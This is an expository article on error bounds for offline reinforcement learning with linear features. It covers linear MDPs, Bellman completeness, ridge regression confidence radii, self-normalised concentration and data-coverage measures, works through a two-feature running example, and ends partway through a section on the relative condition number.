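# Error bounds for offline reinforcement learning with linear features: how they depend on data coverage, feature dimension and horizon

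## What is estimated, from what data, and the notation

Reinforcement learning is the branch of machine learning that studies sequences of decisions. An agent acts, its situation changes, and it receives a reward. The aim is to choose actions that maximize the total reward. In the best-known applications, the agent learns by trial and error, usually in a simulator. In offline reinforcement learning (called batch reinforcement learning in older papers), the agent must learn only from a fixed record of past decisions and their results. In *Offline Reinforcement Learning in Large State Spaces*, Jiang and Xie (2025) name adaptive clinical trials, recommendation systems and online education as typical uses. Accurate simulators of patients or students are hard to build, and an algorithm that experiments on real ones can do harm before it has learned much.

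Offline reinforcement learning has two main tasks, both of which use past data. Policy evaluation estimates how much reward a given decision rule would collect if used, and policy learning searches for a good rule. Yin, Wang and Wang (2025), in *On the Statistical Complexity for Offline and Low-Adaptive Reinforcement Learning with Structures*, give the example of a trader who learns a strategy from past data and then evaluates it, also on past data, before risking money on it. Both tasks produce estimates with some error, and an error bound is a number that the error stays below with high probability.

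### The decision process and its value functions

An episode lasts H steps, where H is called the horizon. At step h the agent is in a state s_h, takes an action a_h and receives a reward r_h between 0 and 1. For example, the state might be a patient's test results and the action a dose. The next state s_{h+1} is drawn from a probability distribution P_h(· | s_h, a_h), which depends only on the current state and action. A process with this property is a Markov decision process, or MDP. When there are finitely many states and actions, S is the number of states and A the number of actions. A policy π is a rule that gives, for each step and state, an action or a probability distribution over actions.

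Two functions measure what a policy is worth. V_h^π(s) is the expected sum of rewards from step h to the end of the episode for an agent that starts in s and follows π. Q_h^π(s,a) is the same expectation when the agent first takes action a, whether or not π would have chosen it, and follows π afterwards. Both lie between 0 and H, and the Bellman equation ties them together:

Q_h^π(s,a) = r_h(s,a) + E[V_{h+1}^π(s′)], V_h^π(s) = E_{a∼π}[Q_h^π(s,a)], V_{H+1}^π = 0,

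where r_h(s,a) is the mean reward and s′ the random next state. With the rewards and probabilities in hand, anyone could compute the values exactly, starting at step H and working backwards.

Replacing the true Q on the right-hand side of the equation with any function f of the next state and action gives the Bellman backup for π, written T_h^π. It adds the reward to the average of f over the next state and the action that π takes there. The optimality backup T_h uses the largest f(s′,a′) over all actions instead of the average over π's action. Applying T_h backwards, starting from zero after the last step, gives Q*, the Q-function of the best policy π*, which takes the action with the largest Q* in every state. The suboptimality of a learned policy is the value of π* minus the value of that policy.

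### The dataset

The dataset consists of K episodes of H steps each, or N = KH transitions (s, a, r, s′). The behaviour policy chose the recorded actions, and the target policy is the one to evaluate or compete with. Jin, Yang and Wang (2020), in *Is Pessimism Provably Efficient for Offline RL?*, require only that each recorded reward and next state follow the decision process, given the state and action before them. The actions may be arbitrary. For example, an experimenter could have changed the behaviour policy after every episode in response to the results.

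Some theorems instead assume independent transitions, whose state-action pairs come from a fixed distribution and need not form episodes. Che (2025), in *A Tutorial*, distinguishes these from data that a policy generates by running whole episodes. The difference matters only under weak assumptions on the value functions. The guarantees in *Trajectory Data Suffices for Statistically Efficient Policy Evaluation in Fixed-Horizon Offline RL* (Tkachuk, Szepesvári and Tan, 2025) require complete episodes and, for policy evaluation, a known behaviour policy.

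An online agent can collect more data where its estimates are uncertain. The algorithm in *Provably Efficient Reinforcement Learning with Linear Function Approximation* (Jin, Wang and colleagues, 2019) encourages this by adding to each estimated value a bonus that is large where data are scarce and shrinks as the agent collects data there. An offline agent cannot collect more data, so it cannot correct its estimate of an action that looks good because of two lucky rewards, or learn about a state that the behaviour policy never visited. Offline algorithms for policy learning therefore often subtract this quantity from the estimated values, and their accuracy depends on coverage, which is how well the data represent the states and actions the target policy would encounter.

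Importance sampling corrects for the difference between the two policies by weighting each whole episode by how much more likely it is under the target policy than under the behaviour policy. It needs no model of the values, but it can discard most of the data. Jiang and Xie illustrate this with a process that has one state and two actions. The behaviour policy picks each action with probability 1/2, and the target policy always takes the same one. Every step multiplies an episode's weight by 2 or 0, so on average only one episode in 2^H has nonzero weight, or about one in a million at H = 20. Yet the problem is easy, because about half of all transitions show the reward of the target policy's action. Estimates of Q can use these transitions from every episode, because they pool all transitions from the same state.

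### Linear features and what they assume

When there are many states, most occur in the data once or never, so there is little to pool. A feature map φ solves this by describing each state-action pair with a vector φ(s,a) of d numbers, scaled so that ‖φ(s,a)‖ ≤ 1. The estimate then has the form Q_h(s,a) ≈ φ(s,a)ᵀw_h, and the unknowns at each step are the d entries of w_h. The tabular setting, with a separate value for every pair, is the special case d = SA with one-hot features, where φ(s,a) has a 1 in the position for (s,a) and zeros elsewhere.

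Whether a linear form can be right depends on the process. The strongest of the usual assumptions is the linear MDP, in which the rewards and the transition probabilities are both linear in φ:

r_h(s,a) = φ(s,a)ᵀθ_h, P_h(s′ | s,a) = φ(s,a)ᵀμ_h(s′),

with an unknown vector θ_h and, for every next state, an unknown vector μ_h(s′). Put both into the Bellman equation and φ(s,a) factors out:

Q_h^π(s,a) = φ(s,a)ᵀw_h^π, where w_h^π = θ_h + Σ_{s′} μ_h(s′) V_{h+1}^π(s′).

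Every policy therefore has a linear Q-function. The argument uses only the fact that V_{h+1}^π is a function of the state, so the backup of any function of the state is linear in φ. The linear MDP is less rigid than its name suggests, since with infinitely many states the μ_h(s′) amount to infinitely many free parameters. New work still commonly uses it, for example *Provably Efficient Risk-Sensitive Offline Reinforcement Learning via Optimized Certainty Equivalents* (2026).

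The usual normalisation bounds both ‖θ_h‖ and the total size of μ_h by √d, which gives ‖w_h^π‖ ≤ H√d. Papers define "total size" differently. Jin, Yang and Wang sum ‖μ_h(s′)‖ over all next states, which, read literally, rules out many tabular processes. For example, if there is one action and the transitions permute S states, the sum is S, which exceeds √d = √S. The bound on w_h^π needs only the weaker condition that ‖Σ_{s′} f(s′)μ_h(s′)‖ ≤ √d for every f with values in [0,1], which every tabular process satisfies.

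Bellman completeness is weaker than the linear MDP assumption because it requires only that the backup of a *linear* function be linear. The weakest assumption is that Q^π is linear for every policy π. *Provable Benefits of Actor-Critic Methods for Offline Reinforcement Learning* (Zanette, Wainwright and Brunskill, 2021) proves that, when completeness refers to the backups T_h^π of all policies in the class, each assumption implies the next and neither implication can be reversed.

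Their counterexamples are small enough to check by hand. In one, an agent starts in the middle of a line of states, chooses left or right once, and must then continue in that direction to the end, where it receives +1 on the right and −1 on the left. The −1 reward is outside the range [0,1], but this does not matter here. Let φ be a single number, +1 for every move right and −1 for every move left. In a linear MDP, the transition probabilities would be μ_h(s′) after a move right and −μ_h(s′) after a move left, but these cannot both sum to one. Completeness still holds because the direction never changes, so the backup of φ·θ is φ·θ again, and the final reward is φ itself.

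If we keep this feature for the first step but use (1,0) for right and (0,1) for left from the second step on, every policy's Q-function is still linear, with weight 1 at the first step and weights (1,−1) later. The linear function with weights (1,1) has the value 1 on both sides, so its backup to the first step is 1 for both actions. Completeness fails because any multiple of the single feature takes opposite values for the two actions. This matters because an algorithm backs up its own estimate of the Q-function, which can be any linear function, rather than the true one. In general, linear Q-functions alone are not enough to make learning possible from a moderate amount of data.

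The nesting does not carry over to the optimality backup T_h. *Learning Near Optimal Policies with Low Inherent Bellman Error* (Zanette, Lazaric and colleagues, 2020) shows that completeness under T_h and linear Q-functions for all policies do not imply each other. Che draws the two as overlapping regions and labels the overlap "linear MDP", but the overlap also contains the first version of the line example, which is not a linear MDP. It therefore matters which backup a theorem's completeness assumption uses. Fitted Q-evaluation, which estimates the value of a fixed policy by repeated regression, requires completeness for T_h^π, while its counterpart for policy learning requires it for T_h, and a linear MDP satisfies both conditions.

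Definitions of completeness also differ in how they bound the weights. According to *Computationally Efficient RL under Linear Bellman Completeness for Deterministic Dynamics* (2024), many existing definitions bound the Euclidean norm of the weight vectors in a way that excludes even some tabular and linear MDPs.

### The ridge estimate

Estimation copies the backward computation, with a regression in place of each exact backup. At step h every recorded transition i supplies a feature vector φ_i and a response y_i = r_i + V̂_{h+1}(s′_i), the observed reward plus the estimated value of the state that followed. Ridge regression picks the w that minimises Σ_i (y_i − φ_iᵀw)² + λ‖w‖², where λ > 0 keeps the weights from growing without limit in directions that the data barely touches. Setting the gradient to zero gives

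ŵ_h = Λ_h⁻¹ Σ_i φ_i y_i, Λ_h = Σ_i φ_iφ_iᵀ + λI.

The empirical covariance matrix Λ_h is an unnormalised sum over the samples, so it grows with the size of the dataset. Zanette, Wainwright and Brunskill use the same matrix with λ = 1 and describe it as the amount of information in the data for step h. They write it as Σ_h, but Yin and colleagues use Σ_h for the population covariance, which is an expectation and does not grow with the data. Formulas from the two papers therefore differ by a factor of the sample size.

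With one-hot features, Λ_h is diagonal, and its entries are the number of visits to each state-action pair plus λ. For general features, Jin, Wang and colleagues interpret 1/(φᵀΛ⁻¹φ) as the effective number of samples along φ. The inverse is needed because the diagonal entries of Λ can overstate how much data there is along a direction. For example, suppose that d = 2, λ = 1 and all 100 recorded feature vectors equal (1,1)/√2. The effective number of samples along e₁ = (1,0) is just under 2, although the first diagonal entry of Λ is 51, because the data give information only about the sum of the two weights. The square root √(φᵀΛ⁻¹φ) is the elliptical norm of φ, written ‖φ‖_{Λ⁻¹}. When λ = 1, it is also the posterior standard deviation of the prediction φᵀw under a standard normal prior on w and noise of variance one.

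A second small dataset is convenient for calculations. It has d = 2, one-hot features e₁ and e₂, and a single step, so the responses are plain rewards. Of its 100 samples, 90 fall on e₁ and 10 on e₂. With λ = 1,

Λ = diag(91, 11).

The elliptical norm is 1/√91 ≈ 0.105 for e₁ and 1/√11 ≈ 0.302 for e₂, almost three times as large. The ridge estimate divides the two sums of rewards by 91 and 11, whereas the plain average would divide them by 90 and 10. This shrinks the first estimate towards zero by about 1% and the second by about 9%.

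### The common shape of the bounds

Most error bounds for linear features have the same form. Up to a small constant factor,

error ≤ β · Σ_h E_π[ ‖φ(s_h,a_h)‖ in the Λ_h⁻¹ norm ].

The expectation is over the states and actions that the policy π visits, where π is the target policy in evaluation and the best policy in policy learning. Multiplying the elliptical norm by the confidence radius β bounds the error of one regression, and the sum adds up the errors of all H regressions. In the theorem of Jin, Yang and Wang, the constant factor is 2, λ is 1, and β = c·dH·√log(2dHK/δ), where c is an absolute constant and δ is the probability that the bound fails. Zanette, Wainwright and Brunskill use a radius of order √d for values of at most 1, which is about H√d on the scale used here. They also take the norm of the average feature vector instead of the average of the norms, which never makes the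 bound larger.

The feature dimension d enters through both factors. In β it appears openly. In the elliptical norm it is hidden, and a short calculation brings it out. For one step of K episodes,

Σ_i φ_iᵀΛ⁻¹φ_i = trace(Λ⁻¹(Λ − λI)) = d − λ·trace(Λ⁻¹) < d,

so the squared norm, averaged over the recorded vectors, is below d/K. (In the example with Λ = diag(91, 11) the sum is 90/91 + 10/11 ≈ 1.90, a little under d = 2.) Where the target policy visits roughly what the data contains, a typical elliptical norm is thus about √(d/K). Multiplying it by a radius of order dH and summing over H steps gives d^{3/2}H²/√K, which is the rate that Jin, Yang and Wang state, up to a logarithm, for data that covers the best policy well. At this rate, twice as many features need eight times as many episodes for the same guarantee. If the feature vectors that the best policy visits span only a few dimensions,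 however many d has, the same paper's rate improves to dH²/√K: the √d from the norm disappears, and the d inside β stays.

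## Bounding the error of a single ridge regression

When an episode has only one step, the Q-function is the mean reward, and the ridge estimate is an ordinary regression of rewards on features. Suppose the mean reward is exactly linear, so that r_i = φ_iᵀw + ε_i for i = 1, …, K, where w is unknown and ε_i is noise with mean zero. We want an upper bound on |φᵀŵ − φᵀw| that holds with high probability. The derivation follows *Online Least Squares Estimation with Self-Normalized Processes* (Abbasi-Yadkori, Pál and Szepesvári, 2011).

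### Splitting the error

Put the rewards into ŵ = Λ⁻¹Σ_i φ_i r_i, and write Σ_i φ_iφ_iᵀ as Λ − λI:

ŵ = Λ⁻¹(Λ − λI)w + Λ⁻¹Σ_i φ_iε_i.

Subtracting w leaves two terms:

ŵ − w = Λ⁻¹S − λΛ⁻¹w, where S = Σ_i φ_iε_i.

If rewards were not random, the noise term Λ⁻¹S would vanish, leaving the λ term. This term shrinks the estimated weights towards zero, by about 1% for the first weight and 9% for the second in the running example with Λ = diag(91, 11).

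To get the error of a prediction, multiply by φᵀ and apply the Cauchy-Schwarz inequality in the Λ⁻¹ norm, |xᵀΛ⁻¹y| ≤ ‖x‖_{Λ⁻¹}‖y‖_{Λ⁻¹}, to each term:

|φᵀ(ŵ − w)| ≤ ‖φ‖_{Λ⁻¹} · ( ‖S‖_{Λ⁻¹} + λ‖w‖_{Λ⁻¹} ).

Every eigenvalue of Λ is at least λ, so ‖w‖_{Λ⁻¹} ≤ ‖w‖/√λ and the last term is at most √λ‖w‖. The direction φ now appears only in the elliptical norm, and the noise appears only in ‖S‖_{Λ⁻¹}.

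### The self-normalised inequality

The sum S grows as data accumulate, but so does Λ, and the norm ‖S‖_{Λ⁻¹} grows very little. Statisticians call this norm self-normalised because the matrix that rescales S comes from the same feature vectors as S.

The inequality needs one assumption about the noise. Given everything that happened before reward i, including the choice of φ_i, the noise must satisfy E[exp(cε_i)] ≤ exp(c²σ²/2) for every number c. Noise with this property is σ-sub-Gaussian. Mean-zero noise that lies in an interval of length 1 has it with σ = 1/2, which covers all rewards between 0 and 1. There is no assumption about how the feature vectors arose: φ_i may depend on all earlier rewards. Then, with probability at least 1 − δ,

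‖S‖²_{Λ⁻¹} ≤ σ² · [ log(det Λ / λ^d) + 2·log(1/δ) ].

The proof is short. Fix a vector ν and define

M(ν) = exp( νᵀS/σ − ½νᵀ(Λ − λI)ν ).

This is a product with one factor per sample, exp(νᵀφ_iε_i/σ − ½(νᵀφ_i)²), and by the sub-Gaussian assumption each factor has conditional expectation at most 1. So E[M(ν)] ≤ 1. The ν that makes M(ν) largest would give the best bound, but it depends on the noise, so nobody can fix it in advance. The way round this is to average M(ν) over a Gaussian distribution of ν with mean zero and covariance I/λ. The average M̄ still has expectation at most 1, and the Gaussian integral has a closed form:

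M̄ = (λ^d / det Λ)^{1/2} · exp( ‖S‖²_{Λ⁻¹} / 2σ² ).

By Markov's inequality, M̄ exceeds 1/δ with probability at most δ, and taking logarithms gives the bound. A further argument extends the bound to all sample sizes at once, so an analyst can recompute it as the dataset grows without adjusting δ. This averaging technique predates its use in reinforcement learning. *A variational approach to dimension-free self-normalized concentration* (Chugg and Ramdas, 2025) traces the sub-Gaussian bound to 2004 work by de la Peña and colleagues and recovers it exactly by a different proof.

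What remains is the determinant. The product of d eigenvalues is at most the d-th power of their average, and the trace of Λ is at most λd + K because ‖φ_i‖ ≤ 1. Hence log(det Λ/λ^d) ≤ d·log(1 + K/(λd)), and the full bound reads

|φᵀ(ŵ − w)| ≤ β·‖φ‖_{Λ⁻¹} for every φ at once, with
β = σ√( d·log(1 + K/(λd)) + 2·log(1/δ) ) + √λ‖w‖.

Anyone with the data can use the determinant itself, which never makes β larger. The norm ‖w‖ is unknown, so the user has to supply an upper bound.

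Published versions of this formula contain two errors. The 2011 preprint prints det(λI) with exponent +1/2 in two places where its own proof gives −1/2, which matters unless λ = 1. The conference version, *Improved Algorithms for Linear Stochastic Bandits* by Abbasi-Yadkori, Pál and Szepesvári, also gives a simplified noise term, σ√(d·log((1 + K/λ)/δ)) in the present notation. This term is valid but looser for d ≥ 2, and it does not follow for d = 1 because its coefficient on log(1/δ) is 1 where the inequality has 2.

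### The widths in the running example

The example has d = 2, K = 100 and λ = 1. Take σ = 1/2 and δ = 0.05. With one-hot features each weight is a mean reward between 0 and 1, so ‖w‖ ≤ √2. Then

β = ½·√(2·log 51 + 2·log 20) + √2 ≈ ½·√(7.86 + 5.99) + √2 ≈ 1.861 + 1.414 ≈ 3.28.

With elliptical norms of 0.105 and 0.302, this gives error widths of about 0.34 on e₁, which has 90 samples, and 0.99 on e₂, which has 10. The bound on e₁ is crude but usable, while the bound on e₂ is nearly uninformative because the mean reward is already known to lie between 0 and 1. Even if all ten rewards on e₂ were zero, the interval would exclude only mean rewards above 0.99.

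Some of this width is an artefact of the derivation. The λ term contributes √2 × 0.302 ≈ 0.43 to the width on e₂, although the actual shrinkage there is at most 1/11 ≈ 0.09. Most of the excess comes from replacing ‖w‖_{Λ⁻¹} by ‖w‖/√λ, which ignores what the data add to the eigenvalues of Λ. Keeping λ‖w‖_{Λ⁻¹} and maximising it over weights between 0 and 1 gives √(1/91 + 1/11) ≈ 0.32 instead of 1.41. The radius then falls to about 2.18 and the width on e₂ to 0.66. Theory papers rarely include this refinement because the term does not affect the rate, but it matters a good deal with ten samples.

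### Where the factor √d comes from

The norm ‖S‖_{Λ⁻¹} equals the largest value of φᵀΛ⁻¹S/‖φ‖_{Λ⁻¹} over all φ, so bounding it bounds the error from noise, relative to ‖φ‖_{Λ⁻¹}, in every direction at once. This is necessary when the choice of φ depends on the data, as it does when an algorithm picks the φ with the highest estimated reward.

Suppose instead that someone fixes φ before seeing any rewards, and that the feature vectors in the dataset are also fixed. Then φᵀΛ⁻¹S = Σ_i a_iε_i with constant coefficients a_i = φᵀΛ⁻¹φ_i, whose squares sum to

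Σ_i a_i² = φᵀΛ⁻¹(Λ − λI)Λ⁻¹φ ≤ ‖φ‖²_{Λ⁻¹}.

A weighted sum of independent sub-Gaussian variables is itself sub-Gaussian, so with probability at least 1 − δ the noise part of the error is at most σ√(2·log(2/δ))·‖φ‖_{Λ⁻¹}, with no explicit dimension factor. For M directions fixed in advance, giving each a failure probability of δ/M changes the factor multiplying ‖φ‖_{Λ⁻¹} to σ√(2·log(2M/δ)), which grows with M only as √(log M). In the running example, the noise part of the radius is 1.36 for one fixed direction and 1.48 for e₁ and e₂ together, compared with 1.86 for all directions.

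A bound that must hold for every direction φ depends on d again, even when the dataset is fixed. If the noise terms are independent with variance σ², the expected value of ‖S‖²_{Λ⁻¹} is σ²·trace(Λ⁻¹(Λ − λI)), which is just below σ²d when the data cover all d directions well. Each dimension contributes at most σ² to this expected value, and the error for the worst φ includes every contribution. With Gaussian noise and λ = 0, ‖S‖²_{Λ⁻¹}/σ² has exactly a chi-squared distribution with d degrees of freedom, and the textbook confidence ellipsoid is built on its quantiles (*Vector-valued self-normalized concentration inequalities beyond sub-Gaussianity*, 2025). For d = 2 the 95% quantile is 5.99, which equals 2·log(1/δ) at δ = 0.05. The self-normalised inequality adds log(det Λ/λ^d) = log 1001 ≈ 6.91 to this.

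That addition allows for adaptive data, where earlier rewards influence later feature vectors. The textbook ellipsoid is no longer valid for such data, according to *Time-Uniform Self-Normalized Concentration for Vector-Valued Processes* (2023). Khamaru, Deshpande and colleagues show the failure in a simple simulation in *Near-optimal inference in adaptive linear regression* (2021). An algorithm chose 1,000 times between two actions, both with mean reward 0.3, mostly taking the one that looked better so far and occasionally exploring. Over 5,000 repetitions, the rescaled error of the least-squares estimate was far from normally distributed, and the distribution of the share of samples that went to one action had two separate peaks. This happens because an action with unlucky early rewards gets few further trials, so its low estimate persists, while an overestimated action gets more trials,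 which correct the estimate. Abbasi-Yadkori and colleagues name three earlier papers on linear bandits (the one-step online version of this problem) that treated adaptive data as if it were fixed.

Khamaru and colleagues also proved that the extra width is not just a weakness of the proof. For K at least of order d³, there is a rule for collecting the data and a single direction v for which every estimator has, for some w, an expected squared error in that direction of at least a constant times

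σ²·d·log K,

after division by the squared elliptical norm of v (with λ = 0). Under the worst kind of adaptivity, then, even one direction fixed in advance costs √(d·log K). *Statistical Limits of Adaptive Linear Models* (2023) starts from this result and looks for estimators whose error depends on the degree of adaptivity.

Which version applies to an offline dataset depends on how the data were collected. If a behaviour policy fixed in advance chose all the actions in a one-step problem, the noise is independent of the features, so one can condition on the features and use the narrower fixed-design bounds. This argument fails if an experimenter adjusted the policy in response to results. Collecting data in batches is a middle case. Hu and Simchi-Levi (2026), in *Tight Sequential Confidence Intervals for Online Kernel Regression*, list several online algorithms that do this so that fixed-design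 intervals remain valid. The benefit can be large when there are few actions. Chu, Li and colleagues (2011), in *Contextual Bandits with Linear Payoff Functions*, proved that the total reward an online algorithm loses in T rounds is of order √(Td), with the number of actions appearing only inside a logarithm. With more than one step, the regression targets contain value estimates from the same data, which creates a further dependence that a later section covers.

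### Pointwise error and average error

Textbooks on regression usually quote a different quantity, the squared error averaged over the training points. With a fixed design, noise variance σ² and λ = 0, its expected value is exactly

E[ (1/K)·Σ_i (φ_iᵀ(ŵ − w))² ] = σ²d/K.

Ridge regression reduces the noise part of the error, and its shrinkage adds at most λ‖w‖²/(4K). If the noise is Gaussian, no method can guarantee a mean squared error below σ²d/K for every w. This is a special case of another lower bound of Khamaru and colleagues. In the running example, σ²d/K is 0.005, which is a root-mean-square error of about 0.07, far below the widths of 0.34 and 0.99.

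Getting the same rate on new samples from the training distribution, rather than on the recorded points, requires the noise to have bounded variance given the features. *Linear regression through PAC-Bayesian truncation* (2010) shows that bounding the overall variance of the response is not enough, because with two one-hot features the expected squared error of any estimator can then be as large as 1/(4√K). Rewards between 0 and 1 always have variance at most 1/4, so the problem does not arise here.

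The Λ norm of the error vector Δ = ŵ − w controls both kinds of error. The bound for all directions is equivalent to ‖Δ‖_Λ ≤ β, and the sum of squared errors at the training points is at most ‖Δ‖²_Λ. The average squared error is therefore at most β²/K, which is of order σ²d/K up to the logarithm. Squaring the pointwise bound at each training point and averaging gives a looser bound of β²d/K, or about σ²d²/K. The extra factor of d appears because each pointwise bound allows for the worst direction of Δ for that φ_i, and a single Δ cannot point in the worst direction for every φ_i.

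The differences grow quickly with the dimension. The table is for d = 100, K = 10,000, σ = 1/2, δ = 0.05 and λ = 1, without the λ term, at a point with a typical elliptical norm of √(d/K) = 0.1.

| Guarantee | Formula | Width |
|---|---|---|
| Root-mean-square error over the training points | σ√(d/K) | 0.05 |
| One fixed direction, fixed design | σ√(2·log(2/δ))·‖φ‖_{Λ⁻¹} | 0.14 |
| One million fixed directions, fixed design | σ√(2·log(2M/δ))·‖φ‖_{Λ⁻¹} | 0.30 |
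| Every direction, fixed design, Gaussian noise | σ·√(chi-squared quantile)·‖φ‖_{Λ⁻¹} | 0.56 |
| Every direction, adaptive data | σ√(d·log(1+K/(λd)) + 2·log(1/δ))·‖φ‖_{Λ⁻¹} | 1.08 |

With a hundred samples per feature, the average error is 0.05, but the guarantee over all directions from the same data is vacuous for rewards in [0,1]. For estimating the values of a finite list of M state-action pairs known in advance, the version with √(log M) is the better choice if the design permits it.

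A small average error is also weak evidence that the error is small at any particular point. In the running example, e₂ makes up only a tenth of the data, so the mean squared error can be 0.005 when the error is 0.22 on e₂ and zero on e₁.

### Tighter radii from 2025 and 2026

The form of β from 2011 is still in everyday use. For example, *Direction-Aware Offline-to-Online Learning in Linear Contextual Bandits* (2026) proves the ridge ellipsoid by the same mixture argument. But there is now a strictly smaller radius. *Finite-sample bounds for multi-output system identification* (2026) moves the λ term under the square root, and Baumgärtner, Simpson and Diehl (2026), in *Gray-Box Optimization using Optimism in the Face of Uncertainty*, state the result in a form that fits the present setting:

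β = √( λ‖w‖² + σ²·[ log(det Λ/λ^d) + 2·log(1/δ) ] ).

The mixture proof gives this if the Gaussian distribution of ν is centred at −w/σ instead of at zero. This is allowed because w is unknown but not random. The integral then contains ‖S − λw‖_{Λ⁻¹}, which equals ‖ŵ − w‖_Λ, so there is no need to bound the noise and the shrinkage separately and add the bounds.

The gain is at most a factor of √2, and the running example nearly reaches this because its two terms are of similar size. The radius falls from 3.28 to 2.34, or to 2.29 with the actual determinant, and the width on e₂ falls from 0.99 to about 0.70. Baumgärtner and colleagues also let the estimate shrink towards any fixed vector μ₀, which replaces ‖w‖ with ‖w − μ₀‖. For mean rewards in [0,1] the natural choice is μ₀ = (½, ½), which halves the norm and reduces the radius to 1.99 and the width on e₂ to 0.60.

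The theorem in *Finite-sample bounds for multi-output system identification* also covers plain least squares (λ = 0) if the data span all directions. It replaces λI inside the determinant with a reference matrix chosen beforehand and multiplies the radius by a factor slightly above 1. It needs no bound on ‖w‖. With the identity as the reference matrix, the running example has a radius of 1.88 and widths of 0.20 and 0.60. If the design is fixed, Hoeffding's inequality applied only to the ten rewards on e₂ gives a width of 0.43.

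The log-determinant term has proved harder to shrink. In kernel regression, which is linear regression with possibly infinitely many features, the log-determinant can grow like a power of K. Hu and Simchi-Levi showed that its square root cannot in general be replaced by a power of log K, although researchers had hoped it could be. Their counterexample is a kernel on a fixed two-dimensional domain with adaptive sampling. With probability at least 6/11, the error at a point fixed in advance is of the full order, including the square root of the log-determinant. Whether the replacement is possible for the most popular kernels remains open. For d linear features the log-determinant is only of order d·log K, and the lower bound of Khamaru and colleagues already has that order.

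Chugg and Ramdas compare determinant bounds with bounds that grow like √(d·log κ), where κ is the ratio of the largest to the smallest eigenvalue. The condition-number bound tends to be tighter when κ is small, and the determinant bound when many eigenvalues are small. They also prove a version that estimates the noise variance from the data, which helps when the rewards vary much less than their range allows.

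Chen, Qian and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Normalized Martingales and Uniform Regret Bounds for Linear Regression*, asked whether the regularisation could be dropped, which would make the bound independent of the scale of the features. They proved that for adaptive data and d > 1, no useful bound of this kind exists in general. Such a bound does exist, and has no log-determinant, if the data are "smooth", meaning that, given the past, no feature vector is more than a constant factor more likely than under some fixed reference distribution. Many logged datasets satisfy this condition. If the states in a one-step problem are independent draws and there are A actions, no behaviour policy, even an adaptive one, can make a state-action pair more than A times as likely as uniformly random actions would.

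## Measuring how well the data covers a policy

The error bound for one regression is the radius β times the elliptical norm ‖φ‖_{Λ⁻¹}. We can compute this norm from the dataset for any given φ. A theorem, however, must bound the norm before the data is collected, for the states and actions that the target policy visits. This requires an assumption that compares the behaviour policy with the target policy. The literature uses about half a dozen such assumptions. They differ a good deal in strictness, and some contain a factor of d that does not appear in the final rate.

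The measures below refer to a single step h, and theorems take their maximum or sum over the steps. Σ_b and Σ_π are the expectations of φφᵀ under the behaviour policy and the target policy, and A ⪯ B means that B − A has no negative eigenvalues. With K independent episodes, Λ is close to KΣ_b + λI, and a matrix Chernoff bound gives Λ ⪰ ½(KΣ_b + λI) with probability at least 1 − δ if λ ≥ 8·log(d/δ). The calculations below replace Λ with KΣ_b + λI. Under this condition, the norm with Λ can exceed the norm with its replacement by a factor of at most √2, and if λ = 1 there is a further logarithmic factor. In the running example, taking the shares of 90% and 10% as exact probabilities gives Σ_b = diag(0.9, 0.1).

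### The smallest eigenvalue

The strictest common assumption is that the data covers every direction. Its measure is κ, the smallest eigenvalue of Σ_b, and theorems that use it require κ > 0. Che calls this feature coverage and describes it as the requirement that the features in the dataset span all d dimensions. It gives a bound on the elliptical norm of any feature vector, whichever policy visits it:

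φᵀΛ⁻¹φ ≤ ‖φ‖²/(κK) ≤ 1/(κK).

It also controls the weights themselves, since ‖ŵ − w‖ ≤ β/√(κK). No other measure in this section does that.

Subtracting λ from the smallest eigenvalue of Λ and dividing by K gives an estimate of κ. In the running example, this is (11 − 1)/100 = 0.1. The calculation does not use the target policy.

A rate that treats κ as a constant can mislead, because κ cannot stay constant as d grows. The trace of Σ_b is the sum of its d eigenvalues, so

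dκ ≤ trace(Σ_b) = E_b[‖φ‖²] ≤ 1, and therefore κ ≤ 1/d.

κ reaches its maximum, 1/d, only when Σ_b = I/d, which means that every recorded feature vector has length 1 and the data spreads evenly over all directions. In the example, the maximum is 0.5 and κ is 0.1. Because κ is at most 1/d, the guaranteed norm 1/√(κK) is at least √(d/K), however well the data is designed. If a theorem has the rate dH²/√(κK), its error bound therefore grows at least as fast as d^{3/2}, the same power as in the first section for good coverage of one policy. Papers that scale the features to length √d can have κ = 1, but the same factor of √d appears elsewhere in their rates.

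Logged data rarely has a large κ. In *The Role of Inherent Bellman Error in Offline Reinforcement Learning*, Golowich and Moitra (2024) point out that driving data comes from reasonably good drivers, so it is unlikely to include many records of cars going off cliffs. Such records are unnecessary for a policy that stays on the road. A large κ is also not always enough. When the value functions are linear but not Bellman complete, learning can fail even with κ = 1/d, as a later section explains.

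### Ratios of probabilities

Some older measures ignore the features. Let d^π(s,a) be the probability that policy π is in state s and takes action a at step h, and let d^b(s,a) be the same probability for the behaviour policy. The concentrability coefficient of π is the maximum of the density ratio d^π(s,a)/d^b(s,a) over all state-action pairs. All-policy concentrability is the maximum of this coefficient over policies, while single-policy concentrability is the coefficient of the policy the learner is compared with, usually the best one.

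Jin, Yang and Wang list several dozen earlier papers on offline evaluation and learning that require either a bounded density ratio or a behaviour policy whose probabilities stay above some minimum everywhere. Later work required the data to cover only one policy instead of all policies, and researchers now know the best possible sample size for tabular problems, according to *When Does Trajectory-Level Supervision Permit Efficient Offline Reinforcement Learning?* (2026). The same paper distinguishes density ratios for state-action pairs from the much larger ratios for whole trajectories. In the earlier example with one state and two equally likely actions, the state-action ratio is 2 at every step, but the trajectory ratio is 2^H.

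In the running example, a policy that splits evenly between e₁ and e₂ has ratios 0.5/0.9 ≈ 0.56 and 0.5/0.1 = 5, so its concentrability is 5. Always taking e₁ gives 1/0.9 ≈ 1.11. Always taking e₂ gives 1/0.1 = 10, which is also the all-policy value. This equals 1/κ here because the features are one-hot.

With many states, an analyst cannot compute these ratios directly from the data and has to fit a separate model of them. The measure is also stricter than it needs to be when states share features. Suppose that half of the data has the feature e₁ and half has e₂, while the target policy always visits a pair with the feature (e₁ + e₂)/√2 that never occurs in the data. The density ratio is infinite, but the data determines both weights, and the prediction for the new pair follows from them. *Fast Rates for Offline Contextual Bandits with Forward-KL Regularization under Single-Policy Concentrability*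 (2026) makes the same general point, that the ratio does not precisely describe the quality of the data because its definition does not depend on the function class.

*A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) states that no algorithm can guarantee an improvement on the behaviour policy if the best policy has infinite concentrability. The underlying result is a worst-case one for tabular problems and does not carry over to linear features, as the pair with feature (e₁ + e₂)/√2 shows.

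### The relative condition number

The relative condition number C is the smallest number for which Σ_π ⪯ C·Σ_b. Written out, this means that for every weight vector w,

E_π[(φᵀw)²] ≤ C·E_b[(φᵀw)²].

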